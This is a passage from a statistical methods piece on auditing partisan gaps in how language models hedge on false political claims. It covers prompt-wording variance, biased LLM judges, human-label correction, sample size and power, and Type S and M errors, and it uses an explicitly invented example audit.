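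Some of those answers would have changed without any rephrasing, even at temperature zero. To measure this, Gan and colleagues sent an identical prompt three times for 40 statements per model, and the answer changed in 6.3% of the 320 combinations of statement and model. When they compared three different wordings instead, the answer changed in 10.5%, averaged over the ten ways of choosing three wordings from five. So about three fifths of the instability remained when the wording stayed the same. An auditor who takes one answer per wording would attribute all of the instability to the wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares this mistake to the fixed-effect fallacy in psychology.

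The difference of about 4 points is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 7.5 points if each combination of model and statement counts as a separate unit. Grouping the answers by model widens the interval to −0.5 to 9.0 points, because eight models are a small sample.

The wording affected overall scores more clearly. Across the five wordings, the share of stereotypes a model endorsed varied by 5 points for GPT-OSS 20B and 14 points for Llama-3 70B, with the other models in between. If the rephrasings had changed answers equally often in both directions, the five scores would typically have spanned only about 3 points, so some wordings must have raised or lowered agreement on many statements at once. Such a shift would not change a hedging gap if the shift were equally large on both partisan sides.

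Gan and colleagues also compared ways of choosing prompts for an audit limited to 200 answers per model. They measured error against each model's average score over 360 prompt templates, which vary the task, the role assigned to the model, the source of the belief and the tone. Putting all 200 statements into one randomly chosen template gave an average error of 10.63 points. Drawing 200 random combinations of template and statement reduced the error to 1.86 points, and making sure that every type of template appeared reduced it slightly further, to 1.75 points.

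That ratio of nearly six to one would be too optimistic for an audit of hedging. The 360 templates differ far more than paraphrases do, since some have the model complete a sentence and others have it answer as a military officer. In the worst 2.5% of trials, the one-template audit was off by more than 51 points. *BiAxisBias* measures agreement with stereotypes, not hedging on false claims. Its score is a single rate, so if a template raises agreement with every statement, the whole increase counts as error. A hedging gap is the difference between two rates, so much of that error could cancel.

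### Evidence for large and small effects

Concern about prompt wording began with tests of accuracy. In 2024 Sclar and colleagues reported that formatting choices alone could change accuracy by 76 points. In a large study the same year, Mizrahi and colleagues found significant differences in accuracy between rephrased prompts. Both teams called for tests with several prompts. Messing (2026) cites the 76-point figure in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, but wording had only small effects in his own tests.

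Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and traced much of the models' apparent sensitivity to wording to rigid scoring. One common automatic method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options. Under this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on one benchmark had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when another model read the written answers and judged whether they were correct. Large differences between prompts in older studies may therefore be due more to the scoring than to the models.

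Individual answers were less stable than the averages. Hua and colleagues asked people to check answers to 300 questions, and only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. The changes nearly cancelled out over a whole test, as claim-specific shifts do in a hedging audit with many claims. But the partisan gap can change even when the average doesn't. If a wording lowers hedging by 1.5 points on left-coded claims and raises it by 1.5 on right-coded ones, the overall rate stays the same and the gap grows by 3 points.

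Newer models vary in how much the wording of a prompt affects their accuracy. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues changed the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing their meaning. The most harmful type of paraphrase lowered accuracy by an average of 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.66 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Changes to the prompt accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a model answered correctly. This estimate is an upper bound, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once and couldn't separate the effect of the changes from random variation between runs.

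Rewording has had some of its largest effects on political questions. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, wrote 50 paraphrases of each of seven political statements. They measured the difference between the probability that a model would agree with a statement and the share of Swiss members of parliament who agreed with it. For five models, the standard deviation of this difference across paraphrases was between 23 and 37 points. Llama 3.1 8B answered no to "Innocent individuals have no need to fear state security measures" but yes to a version that began "A person who has not committed any crime".

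These figures probably overstate the instability. The formula that Haller and colleagues print measures each result's distance from zero instead of from the average, so a model with a constant bias would also appear unstable. The models were also older, and their answers became steadier when the prompt included other questions that a politician had already answered. With those questions included, the standard deviation for Llama 3.1 405B fell from 30.1 to 11.5 points. The paraphrases changed each political statement separately, so their effects would mostly average out over many statements. If those effects were independent, even a standard deviation of 30 points per statement would shrink to about 4 points for the average of 50 statements.

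Other tests of political questions found smaller effects from rewording. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, measured how often four families of open models gave their most common answer to a question when the prompt changed. When the instructions were paraphrased, the models gave that answer 94% of the time on factual questions and 89% of the time on questions about opinions and values. Reordering the answer options lowered these shares to 49% and 33%, but a user who asks a chatbot about a rumour doesn't list answer options. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found that paraphrasing sometimes reversed smaller models' votes on parliamentary motions, but larger models' votes were highly stable and the overall political pattern held.

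The evidence is good that rephrasing changes some individual answers, and reasonable that it moves average rates by a few points. None of these studies measured a hedging gap under several wordings, so the 3 points in the invented audit remain an assumption. The result depends on how closely the two sides move together. If each side's hedging rate varied across wordings with a standard deviation of 5 points, which is within the range that the scores in *BiAxisBias* imply, and the shifts on the two sides had a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the gap would be

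5 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 3.2 points

A correlation of 0.95 would lower it to 1.6 points, and one of 0.5 would raise it to 5.0. An auditor could estimate the correlation by testing a model on a few hundred claims from each side in perhaps ten wordings.

### Which rephrasings ask the same question

How much the gap varies also depends on which wordings the auditor includes. Ten neutral questions will probably produce less variance than a list that includes complaints about the media. Romanou and colleagues count a rephrasing as equivalent if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes no information needed to answer. For a false claim, the expected answer is a plain correction. "What do people say about the idea that [claim]?" fails this test because a good answer would describe believers as well as critics, and a judge might label that answer a hedge. "Is there any evidence that [claim]?"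 is borderline because an honest answer may have to mention some weak evidence before rejecting the claim.

Gan and colleagues kept words such as "true" and "plausible" out of their five questions, because asking whether a statement is true differs from asking whether the model agrees with it. An audit of false claims should instead ask about truth in every wording, because "Do you agree that [claim]?" could make a factual question look like a matter of opinion, where a balanced answer is often appropriate.

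Loaded questions, like those Lachenmaier and colleagues asked about German parties, are harder to classify. Like direct questions about a false claim, they call for a correction, but they test a different ability. An auditor who includes both types should report a gap for each, because an average would describe neither ability well.

The prompt about the mainstream media passes the expected-answer test, because the claim is just as false when a user complains about journalists. But the prompt also hints at the user's politics, which may affect the model's answer. An auditor studying ordinary rephrasing would leave such prompts out, while one studying whether models flatter partisan users would include them, preferably with equally charged prompts from the left, and compare them with neutral prompts.

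Many researchers use a language model to write the paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues did this too, but they suggest that it may make questions easier by standardising the language. Users make typing errors and leave out words, and in *Brittlebench* the most harmful changes of this kind lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5. Tidy paraphrases may therefore understate how much the gap varies among real users. Prompts from actual conversations would be better, provided that the auditor sets the rules for including them before seeing any results.

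### One fixed prompt or many

Some auditors have a good reason to use only one wording. If a news app has a button that sends each rumour to a chatbot with the same instruction, the app's publisher needs to know the gap under that instruction. The standard error then no longer includes the variance of the gap across wordings, so the 3-point floor disappears. It still includes the claim-by-wording shifts, which are now part of the differences between claims. With 50 claims a side and one draw each, the standard error is 9.2 points, and the auditor can lower it by adding more claims, as far as the supply allows.

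The conclusion then applies only to that prompt, even if the prompt is realistic, because many other prompts are realistic too. Haller and colleagues cite the objection that real users seldom ask chatbots survey questions, and *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes IssueBench, a test that uses requests for help with writing instead. Such requests make an audit more relevant to users, but an audit that uses one of them still tests only one wording. In the invented example, two auditors could each test unlimited claims with a single, different realistic prompt, and one could correctly report a gap of +8 points and the other a gap of +2.

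Choosing the prompt after seeing the results biases the estimated gap. Suppose a model's gap averages zero across wordings, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If an auditor tried five wordings, each with unlimited claims, and published the largest positive gap, that gap would be about 3.5 points on average.

To reach a conclusion that holds across wordings, the auditor can use many wordings without collecting more answers. In the invented audit, the auditor could use each of ten wordings for five left-coded and five right-coded claims. The standard error would fall from 9.6 to 9.2 points, or from 4.2 to 3.0 with 500 claims a side. Each wording has to appear equally often on both sides. Otherwise, the effect of a wording that raises hedging on every claim won't cancel out, and the auditor will mistake it for a partisan gap.

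Auditors who collect several answers per claim can estimate the gap more precisely by changing the wording each time than by repeating the same prompt. With 100 claims and five answers per claim, the standard error is 8.0 points if a claim's five answers all use one wording, and 6.9 points if each uses a different wording. With only one answer per wording, the auditor can't separate the draw variance from the claim-by-wording variance, but doesn't need to separate them to calculate the standard error of the gap.

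## Errors in deciding whether an answer hedges

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct, but judges make mistakes. If a judge makes mistakes equally often on both sides, the measured hedging gap shrinks and the auditor needs more claims to find it. If the judge makes more mistakes on one side, a gap can appear where none exists, and collecting more answers makes that false gap look more certain.

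### Rubric, threshold and judge

Unlike a mathematics benchmark, an audit of hedging has no answer key, so the auditor has to write a rubric that describes what counts as a hedge, set a threshold for how much qualification is too much, and choose a judge to apply both. In Anthropic's measure of "opposing perspectives", for instance, the grader looks for words such as "however" and "although".

Reasonable judges would disagree about whether some answers hedge, as two invented examples show. Asked whether Trump staged the attempt on his life, a model answers that there is no evidence for this, although investigators have not established a clear motive. One judge calls this a hedge because the last clause leaves room for suspicion, while another considers it a plain correction with an accurate detail. Asked whether anyone created or steered Hurricane Milton, a model answers, "Meteorologists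 say that nobody can create or steer a hurricane." One judge accepts this as a correction, but another objects that the answer only reports what meteorologists think, without stating that the claim is false.

A rubric can settle both cases, for example by counting a qualification as a hedge only if it makes the false claim seem more plausible. But judges can still apply the same rubric differently. When Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 regrade answers to 250 of its prompts, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed although one answer merely noted that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives. Claude rated such pairs as uneven. The two models also had different thresholds, which Anthropic couldn't match exactly. Claude's grade came from the probability it assigned to each verdict, so the auditor could choose a cut-off, but GPT-5 returned only the verdict.

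### Equal errors shrink the gap

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of real hedges that the judge labels as hedges, and specificity is the share of plain corrections that it labels as corrections. A "real" hedge here means one that careful people applying the rubric would agree on. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between the true rate and the rate a judge reports, which for hedging is

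judged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Suppose that the judge in the invented audit has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 on both sides. It labels about 88% of answers correctly. The left-coded rate of 27.5% becomes 30.6%, and the right-coded rate of 32.5% becomes 34.4%. The last term of the formula is the same on both sides and cancels in the difference:

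judged gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 5 × 0.75 = 3.75 points

The judge's errors shrink the measured gap to 0.75 of its true size but hardly change the standard error. Because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of claims, the auditor needs (1/0.75)², or about 1.8, times as many claims to offset the shrinkage. An audit with this judge and 90 claims a side is about as informative as one with perfect labels and 50. The auditor can't detect the shrinkage from the judge's labels alone.

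### Unequal errors create a gap

Now suppose that the model hedges on 30% of claims from each side, so the true gap is zero. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 on both sides, but its specificity is 0.90 on left-coded claims and 0.85 on right-coded ones. The judged rates are

left: 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.10 = 32.5%

right: 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.15 = 36.0%

and the audit shows a gap of 3.5 points. With one fixed prompt and 50 claims a side, this false gap is significant in about 7% of audits, barely more than the intended 5%. With 500 claims a side the share is 21%, and with 5,000 it is 96%.

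With the same judge, the true gap of 5 points would be measured as 7.1 points. If the judge's specificity were lower on left-coded claims instead, the measured gap would be 0.1 points, and the auditor would miss the real difference no matter how many claims the audit included. Specificity matters more than sensitivity here because most answers are plain corrections. A 5-point difference in sensitivity would produce a false gap of only 1.5 points.

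A judge may have lower specificity on one side because it has a political preference or because the answers themselves differ. For example, if corrections of right-coded rumours more often explain why people believe them, a judge that mistakes such explanations for hedging will have lower specificity on the right even if it prefers neither side.

Several studies suggest that judges' errors tend to lean in one political direction. *PoliticsBench* (2026) describes a test in which three judge models, chosen to span the political range, scored one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one balanced answer. Positive scores meant left-leaning, and the averages were 50 for the left-leaning answer, −62 for the right-leaning one and 15.5 for the balanced one, so on average the judges placed the balanced answer left of centre. They nevertheless agreed closely with one another in the study (kappa of 0.84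 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). The test used only one answer of each kind, so it can't show whether the judges generally treat the sides unequally. The right-leaning answer may have been more extreme. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), language models sorted news articles into left, right and centre, and almost every pair of models differed significantly in the kinds of mistakes they made.

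Overall accuracy doesn't reveal such a problem. The lopsided judge in the example labels 88.5% of left-coded answers and 85% of right-coded answers correctly, so a check on a mixed sample would find a respectable accuracy of about 87%. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) similarly warns that when models label text for social scientists, an accuracy score can easily hide their tendency to overuse or underuse a label.

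### What agreement between graders shows

Auditors often defend a judge by showing that a second judge agrees with it. When judging even-handedness, Anthropic's main grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs of answers and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar evaluation, human graders agreed with each other on only 85%.

These agreement percentages look better than they are, because most pairs were easy to agree on. The models' even-handedness scores averaged about 90%, and two graders who each called a random 90% of pairs even-handed would agree on 82% by chance. Agreement also doesn't show that the grades are accurate, since two models can make the same mistake. When two people disagree, the cause may be a real ambiguity in the rubric.

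For opposing perspectives, the measure closer to hedging, Anthropic's post reports only the correlation between graders' overall scores for the models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as graders, the correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.86 for even-handedness. With two Claude models as graders, it was 0.89, compared with more than 0.99. Graders therefore seem to agree less about caveats than about even-handedness, but the evidence is thin. Anthropic published scores for six models, and if the correlation of 0.76 covers only those six, its 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.97. Even with a high correlation, one grader could find caveats far more often than the other, as long as both rank the models alike.

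Judge models can agree only moderately with people. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three judge models and three people rated the political stance of 100 answers, and the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.63. This was a hard test because the researchers deliberately picked the type of answer on which the judge models agreed least, but borderline hedges would also be hard to judge.

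### Why a panel of judges may share errors

Running the same judge again removes little of its error. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores for the same answer varied two to four times as much between three judge models as between ten runs of one judge. Judges also accounted for 73% of the variance in a safety benchmark that Messing analysed. Using several judges may therefore help, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

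Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how different the mistakes are. Nine models from seven families each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For every pair, 100 people had given their own answer, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the most common one. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

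9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two related sets of items, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. In a simulation with the same individual error rates but independent errors, the panel was right on about 94% of items. Unanimity was also weak evidence, since the judges were wrong on 9.1% of the items on which all nine agreed.

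Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The strongest correlation between judges' errors, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

The task may explain part of this, because many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous and the most common human answer isn't always the only defensible one. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes, and on a different task, choosing the better of two answers, it was worth 2.0. Nobody knows the figure for hedging. For a partisan audit, the direction of the shared errors matters more than their number. If all nine judges mistake explanation for balance, and explanations are more common on one side, the average of the nine has the same false gap as each judge alone.

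### Hiding the side and comparing pairs

An auditor who suspects that the judge model favours one party can hide the party names from it. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of prompts about a military action that differed only in which country attacked and which was attacked. Two judge models rescored a subset of the answers with the country names masked, and the scores changed little. In a hedging audit, "Democrats created Hurricane Milton" could become "Party A created the hurricane". Masking works less well here because many rumours are recognisable without names. It also doesn't remove differences in style between answers about the two parties, so it can test whether the judge favours a party but can't ensure that its error rate is the same for both.

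Abboud and colleagues had the judge read both answers of a pair together and score the difference from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions. In their rubric, an example of a moderate difference, scored 2, is a violation that is stated for one country but only hedged for the other. Because a judge may favour whichever answer it reads first, they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the scores. The judge also named the favoured country, which gave the difference a direction.

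Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, used both kinds of scoring. One judge compared answers on matched topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, for differences in framing, and another scored each answer separately for helpfulness. The comparative scores depended noticeably on the judge. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for consistent framing when it judged its own answers and 26.8% when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged them. That change of judge moved GPT-5.5 from above xAI's Grok 4.3 in the ranking to below it.

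Comparing answers side by side can expose a selective caveat that looks harmless alone. But this method needs matched pairs, and it shows the judge both sides at once. Answers to two different rumours should also differ somewhat even if the model is fair. To account for such differences, Abboud and colleagues included pairs of fictional countries and countries without recent conflicts. These pairs also scored above zero, and the researchers subtracted that baseline. A hedging audit could use pairs of claims from the same side as a similar control. Labelling each answer separately is simpler for estimating the hedging gap, because it gives a rate for each side.

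### Correcting the estimate with human labels

The most direct check is to have people label a random subset of answers from each side without seeing the judge's verdicts. The auditor can then estimate sensitivity and specificity and solve the earlier formula for the true rate:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the lopsided judge, this gives (0.325 − 0.10)/0.75 = 30% on the left and (0.36 − 0.15)/0.70 = 30% on the right, so the false gap disappears. The correction has to use each side's own error rates. An auditor who pooled the labels would use the average specificity of 0.875 for both sides, and the false gap would grow from 3.5 to 4.8 points. Correcting with pooled rates enlarges any measured gap, as if errors had shrunk a real one.

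Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows the same failure with real data. He compared two models instead of two political sides, using biology questions with known answers. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw labels made it look 12.7 points less accurate, with a 95% interval from −17.3 to −7.9. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on only one of them moved the estimate to −33.0. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, and with separate error rates for each model, the same formula gave an interval more than 100 points wide.

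Another method, prediction-powered inference, did better. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose people find hedges in 27% of a random sample of 100 left-coded answers. The judge finds them in 30% of the same sample but in 32.5% of all left-coded answers, which suggests the sample contains slightly too few hedges, so the method raises the estimate from 27% to about 29%. In Fiedler's biology test, the method got the direction right but overestimated the size, at +14.9 points.

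The number of human labels still limits how small a gap an audit can detect. Suppose an audit uses one fixed prompt, thousands of claims a side and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90. With 100 human labels a side, the standard error of the gap is 6.5 points from those labels alone, 6.0 with the formula above and 4.4 with prediction-powered inference. Prediction-powered inference needs 400 labels a side to reach 2.2 points. Testing whether the judge's error rates differ between the sides takes even more labels, roughly 1,000 a side for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in specificity.

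The invented audit has only 100 answers, so people can label all of them. This removes the judge model's errors but not human ones, so at least two people with different politics should label each answer, masked where possible.

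## How small a gap an audit can detect

Even if people label every answer correctly, the estimated gap is uncertain because it varies with the claims, the wording and the sampled answers. With 50 claims per side, one wording and one sampled answer per claim, the hypothetical audit has at least an 80% chance of detecting a hedging gap only if the gap is about 27 points or larger. To detect a 5-point gap as reliably, the auditor would need about 890 claims per side and ten wordings.

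### The variance of the gap

Suppose the auditor takes n claims from each side, presents every claim in the same W wordings and collects R draws for each wording of each claim. With the variances of the invented audit,

variance of the gap = (2/n) × [0.09 + 0.03/W + 0.09/(W × R)] + 0.0009/W

The square brackets contain the claim variance, the claim-by-wording variance and the draw variance, and the last term is the gap variance across wordings. Adding claims shrinks every term except the last. Adding wordings shrinks every term except the claim variance, and adding draws per wording shrinks only the draw variance term.

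With 50 claims a side, one wording and one draw, the standard error of the estimated gap is 9.6 points, so an estimate has to be at least 1.96 × 9.6, or about 19 points, from zero to be significant. But a true gap of 19 points would give a significant result only half the time, because half of the estimates would be smaller than the true gap. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, so the smallest detectable gap is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, or 27 points. For a 90% chance, the gap would have to be about 3.2 standard errors, or 31 points.

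| Claims per side | Wordings | Draws per wording | Answers in total | Smallest detectable gap | Power for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 27.0 points | 8% |
| 50 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 21.8 points | 10% |
| 50 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 18.1 points | 12% |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 11.7 points | 22% |
| 500 | 10 | 1 | 10,000 | 6.3 points | 61% |
| 890 | 10 | 1 | 17,800 | 5.0 points | 80% |

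Three of these audits each collect 1,000 answers. Using ten times as many claims lowers the smallest detectable gap far more than using ten wordings, and using ten wordings lowers it more than repeating one prompt ten times. An auditor can lower it further, to 8.5 points, with the same 1,000 answers by using 500 claims from each side and giving each of ten wordings to 50 claims from each side.

All rows assume perfect labels, and the rows with one wording also assume that the auditor knows the variance of the gap across wordings from other research. Errors by the judge from the previous section shrink every gap to three quarters of its size, so with that judge the smallest detectable gap of 27 points would rise to 36.

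### The number of claims for a 5-point gap

To find the number of claims, the auditor sets the standard error to the target gap divided by 2.8 and solves the formula for n:

n = 2 × [0.09 + 0.03/W + 0.09/(W × R)] / [(gap/2.8)² − 0.0009/W]

For a gap of 5 points, (0.05/2.8)² is about 0.00032. With one wording, the auditor subtracts 0.0009 from this and gets a negative number, so no number of claims is enough. Two wordings are also too few. Three wordings would require about 14,000 claims a side, five about 1,650, ten about 890 and twenty about 700. Even with unlimited wordings, the auditor would need 565 claims a side, because the claim variance remains.

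If finding claims is easier than labeling answers, the auditor can again give each claim only one of the ten wordings. The audit then needs about 1,840 claims per side instead of 890, but only 3,700 answers instead of 17,800.

Miller gives a similar formula for comparing two models on the same questions. In a worked example, the formula gives 969 questions for detecting a 3-point difference, and Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. The example uses a variance of 1/9, but its assumptions imply 1/12, which would lower the figure to about 730. A more serious problem for hedging audits is that the formula leaves out the variance due to wording. With the invented audit's other variances, it gives about 1,320 claims a side for detecting a 5-point gap with one wording, but the smallest gap an audit of that size could detect is 9.8 points.

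### Other variances and matched pairs

Since nobody has published these variances for hedging, an auditor should repeat the calculation with other plausible values. The next table changes one assumption at a time, with one draw per wording throughout. The last column gives the number of claims needed per side to detect a 5-point gap with ten wordings.

| Assumption | 50 claims, 1 wording | 50 claims, 10 wordings | 500 claims, 10 wordings | Claims needed |
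|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented audit | 27.0 | 18.1 | 6.3 | 890 |
| Claim variance 0.15, draw variance 0.03 | 27.0 | 22.3 | 7.5 | 1,370 |
| Claim variance 0.03, draw variance 0.15 | 27.0 | 12.6 | 4.7 | 420 |
| Gap varies across wordings by 1.5 points | 26.0 | 17.9 | 5.8 | 690 |
| Gap varies across wordings by 5 points | 29.2 | 18.4 | 7.2 | 2,980 |
| Matched pairs, correlation 0.6 | 23.7 | 12.6 | 4.7 | 420 |
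| Hedging rate of 5% | 12.5 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 150 |

With 50 claims and one wording, most of these assumptions hardly change the result. The split between claim and draw variance makes no difference, because this audit takes one answer per claim and the total variance is the same. The assumptions matter much more for a large audit, which needs more than three times as many claims if the gap varies across wordings by 5 points instead of 3.

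Matching claims in pairs halves the number needed if the hedging rates for the two claims in each pair have a correlation of 0.6. But 420 good pairs may be harder to find than 890 unmatched claims per side. With only 50 pairs and one wording, matching lowers the smallest detectable gap by little more than 3 points.

The last row is for a model that corrects nearly everything, assuming that the variances of claims and draws shrink in proportion and that the gap varies across wordings by only 1 point. Auditing such a model takes far fewer claims, but a 5-point gap is also a larger relative difference. The model would hedge on perhaps 2.5% of left-coded claims and 7.5% of right-coded ones, which is three times as often.

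The formula also assumes that each claim was chosen independently. Fact-checkers often examine several versions of one rumour, and a list that includes them all contains less information than the same number of unrelated claims. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect with mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of a model's score across samples was 2.7 points when each of 100 problems came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. In the invented audit, the 50 claims on each side could likewise be five versions of each of ten rumours. If three quarters of the claim variance then lay between rumours, roughly the share between Qiu's templates, the smallest detectable gap would rise from 27 to 40 points.

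The effect can also be weak. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, differences between the software projects that supplied the tasks accounted for only about 3% of the variance in a typical system's results. Auditors therefore have to measure the effect, and Qiu found that results from earlier tests can be enough to do this. Results from ten earlier systems predicted, to within 3%, how much a typical new system's score would vary if the 40 test tasks came from two, four or eight projects. Predictions for individual systems were less accurate. Auditors of hedging could plan in the same way if earlier auditors published their results for each claim.

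When an audit has too few groups to estimate the variance, borrowing it is also the only option. Qiu calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole groups, and they contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one project. An audit with one or two wordings has the same trouble estimating how much the gap varies between wordings.

### Rare hedges and the normal approximation

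These calculations assume that the estimated gap is normally distributed. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this assumption for large samples, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that it can fail for the small samples auditors often use. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The intervals for the difference between two models were also too narrow in small samples, whether or not both models answered the same questions.

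The approximation is worst when one outcome is rare. Suppose a model hedges on none of 50 left-coded claims and on 4 of 50 right-coded ones. The textbook formula then gives a standard error of zero for the left-coded rate, as if the auditor knew that the model never hedges on such claims. The resulting interval for the gap runs from +0.5 to +15.5 points, so the gap looks significant.

A better method starts with a Wilson interval for each side, which is the range of true rates from which the observed count doesn't differ significantly. For zero hedges in 50 answers, it runs from 0% to 7%. Combining the two intervals gives a range for the gap of −0.6 to +18.8 points, which includes zero, so the gap is no longer significant. Fisher's exact test, which uses no normal approximation, gives a P value of 0.12.

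The choice of method hardly matters for the earlier result of 14 and 17 hedges. The textbook interval runs from −12 to +24 points, and the Wilson-based interval from −12 to +23. Bowyer and colleagues drew their simulated scores evenly from between 0% and 100%, so their average includes many extreme scores, for which the textbook approximation is poor. They give no sample size above which the approximation becomes safe, because that depends on the case. They recommend the more robust methods, especially Bayesian ones, for every small test, because these are easy to apply and do no worse in large samples.

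### What a significant result means when power is low

Suppose the invented audit, with 50 claims a side and one wording, finds a significant gap. Gelman and Carlin propose two calculations for judging such a result in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014). The Type S error rate (S for sign) is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect.

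Both start from the true gap in standard errors, z, which is 5/9.6 = 0.52 for the invented audit. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, then

power = Φ(z − 1.96) + Φ(−z − 1.96)

The first term, 7.5%, is the probability of a significant estimate with the correct sign, and the second, 0.7%, is the probability of one with the wrong sign. The power is their sum, about 8%. About 8% of significant estimates have the wrong sign, and significant estimates average 23 points in size, 4.6 times the true gap.

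The average significant estimate would be almost the same for other true gaps, about 23 points for a 2-point gap and about 24 for a 10-point gap, because only estimates above 19 points count as significant. Readers can therefore infer very little about the size of the true gap from the size of a significant estimate in this audit. A significant result is also weak evidence that a gap exists, because a 5-point gap raises the chance of such a result from 5% to only 8%.

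Gelman and Carlin discuss a real study that had similar precision. In 2013, psychologists reported that women's voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between phases of the menstrual cycle. The P value was 0.035, which implies a standard error of about 8 points. Polls show that few voters change their minds during a campaign, so Gelman and Carlin considered 2 points a generous estimate of the true difference. If the true difference were 2 points, a study of this design would have a power of 6%. Its significant results would exaggerate the difference almost tenfold on average, and about 24% of them would have the wrong sign.

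A small audit can find a gap even when the true gap is not large, and Gelman and Carlin call it a misconception to assume otherwise. An auditor can make the same mistake by calculating power from the audit's own estimate. If the invented audit found a gap of 20 points and the auditor took this to be the true gap, the calculated power would be 55% and the design would look reasonable. The assumed gap has to come from outside the audit. There is little outside evidence on hedging, so an auditor should calculate the results for a range of gaps, such as 2, 5 and 10 points.

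Larger audits reduce both wrong signs and exaggeration. With 500 claims per side, one wording and a true gap of 5 points, fewer than 1% of significant estimates have the wrong sign, but they still average about twice the true gap. With ten wordings, they average 1.3 times the true gap.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* questions the usefulness of these measures and argues for testing whether an effect exceeds a minimum size, instead of testing it against zero and then worrying about its sign. The invented audit would need an estimate of at least 21 points to show at the 5% level that a positive gap is larger than 5 points. The paper also recommends reporting the smallest estimate that would be significant, here 19 points, which would show readers how coarse the audit is. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, wrote that he would not typically use the two measures because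 he does not want to summarise results by their significance.

### Gaps without a sign

Reporting a gap without its sign makes random error look like bias. If a model has no gap, the signed estimates from repeated audits average zero, but their absolute values average 0.8 standard errors. In the invented audit that is 7.7 points, and three in ten such audits would produce an unsigned gap above 10 points.

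A true gap of 5 points would raise the average unsigned gap only to 8.7 points. A reader who saw an unsigned gap of 8 points could therefore hardly tell a model with a true gap of 5 points from a model with none. Averaging the results of several such audits would not remove the upward bias, because each unsigned estimate contains it.

The simplest solution is to publish the signed gap with its interval. If an audit reports only the unsigned gap and its standard error, a reader can subtract the squared standard error from the squared gap. Over many audits, the result averages to the square of the true gap. In a single audit it is often negative, which indicates that noise alone could explain the reported gap.

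### Testing for the absence of a gap

A non-significant result does not show that a model is neutral, because a small audit can miss a real gap. A company that wanted a non-significant result could make one more likely by commissioning a small audit.

An equivalence test requires evidence for a claim of neutrality. The auditor first chooses a limit, such as ±5 points, within which a gap would be too small to matter. The auditor then runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a gap of +5 points or more and the other to rule out a gap of −5 points or less. Both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, lies entirely between −5 and +5.

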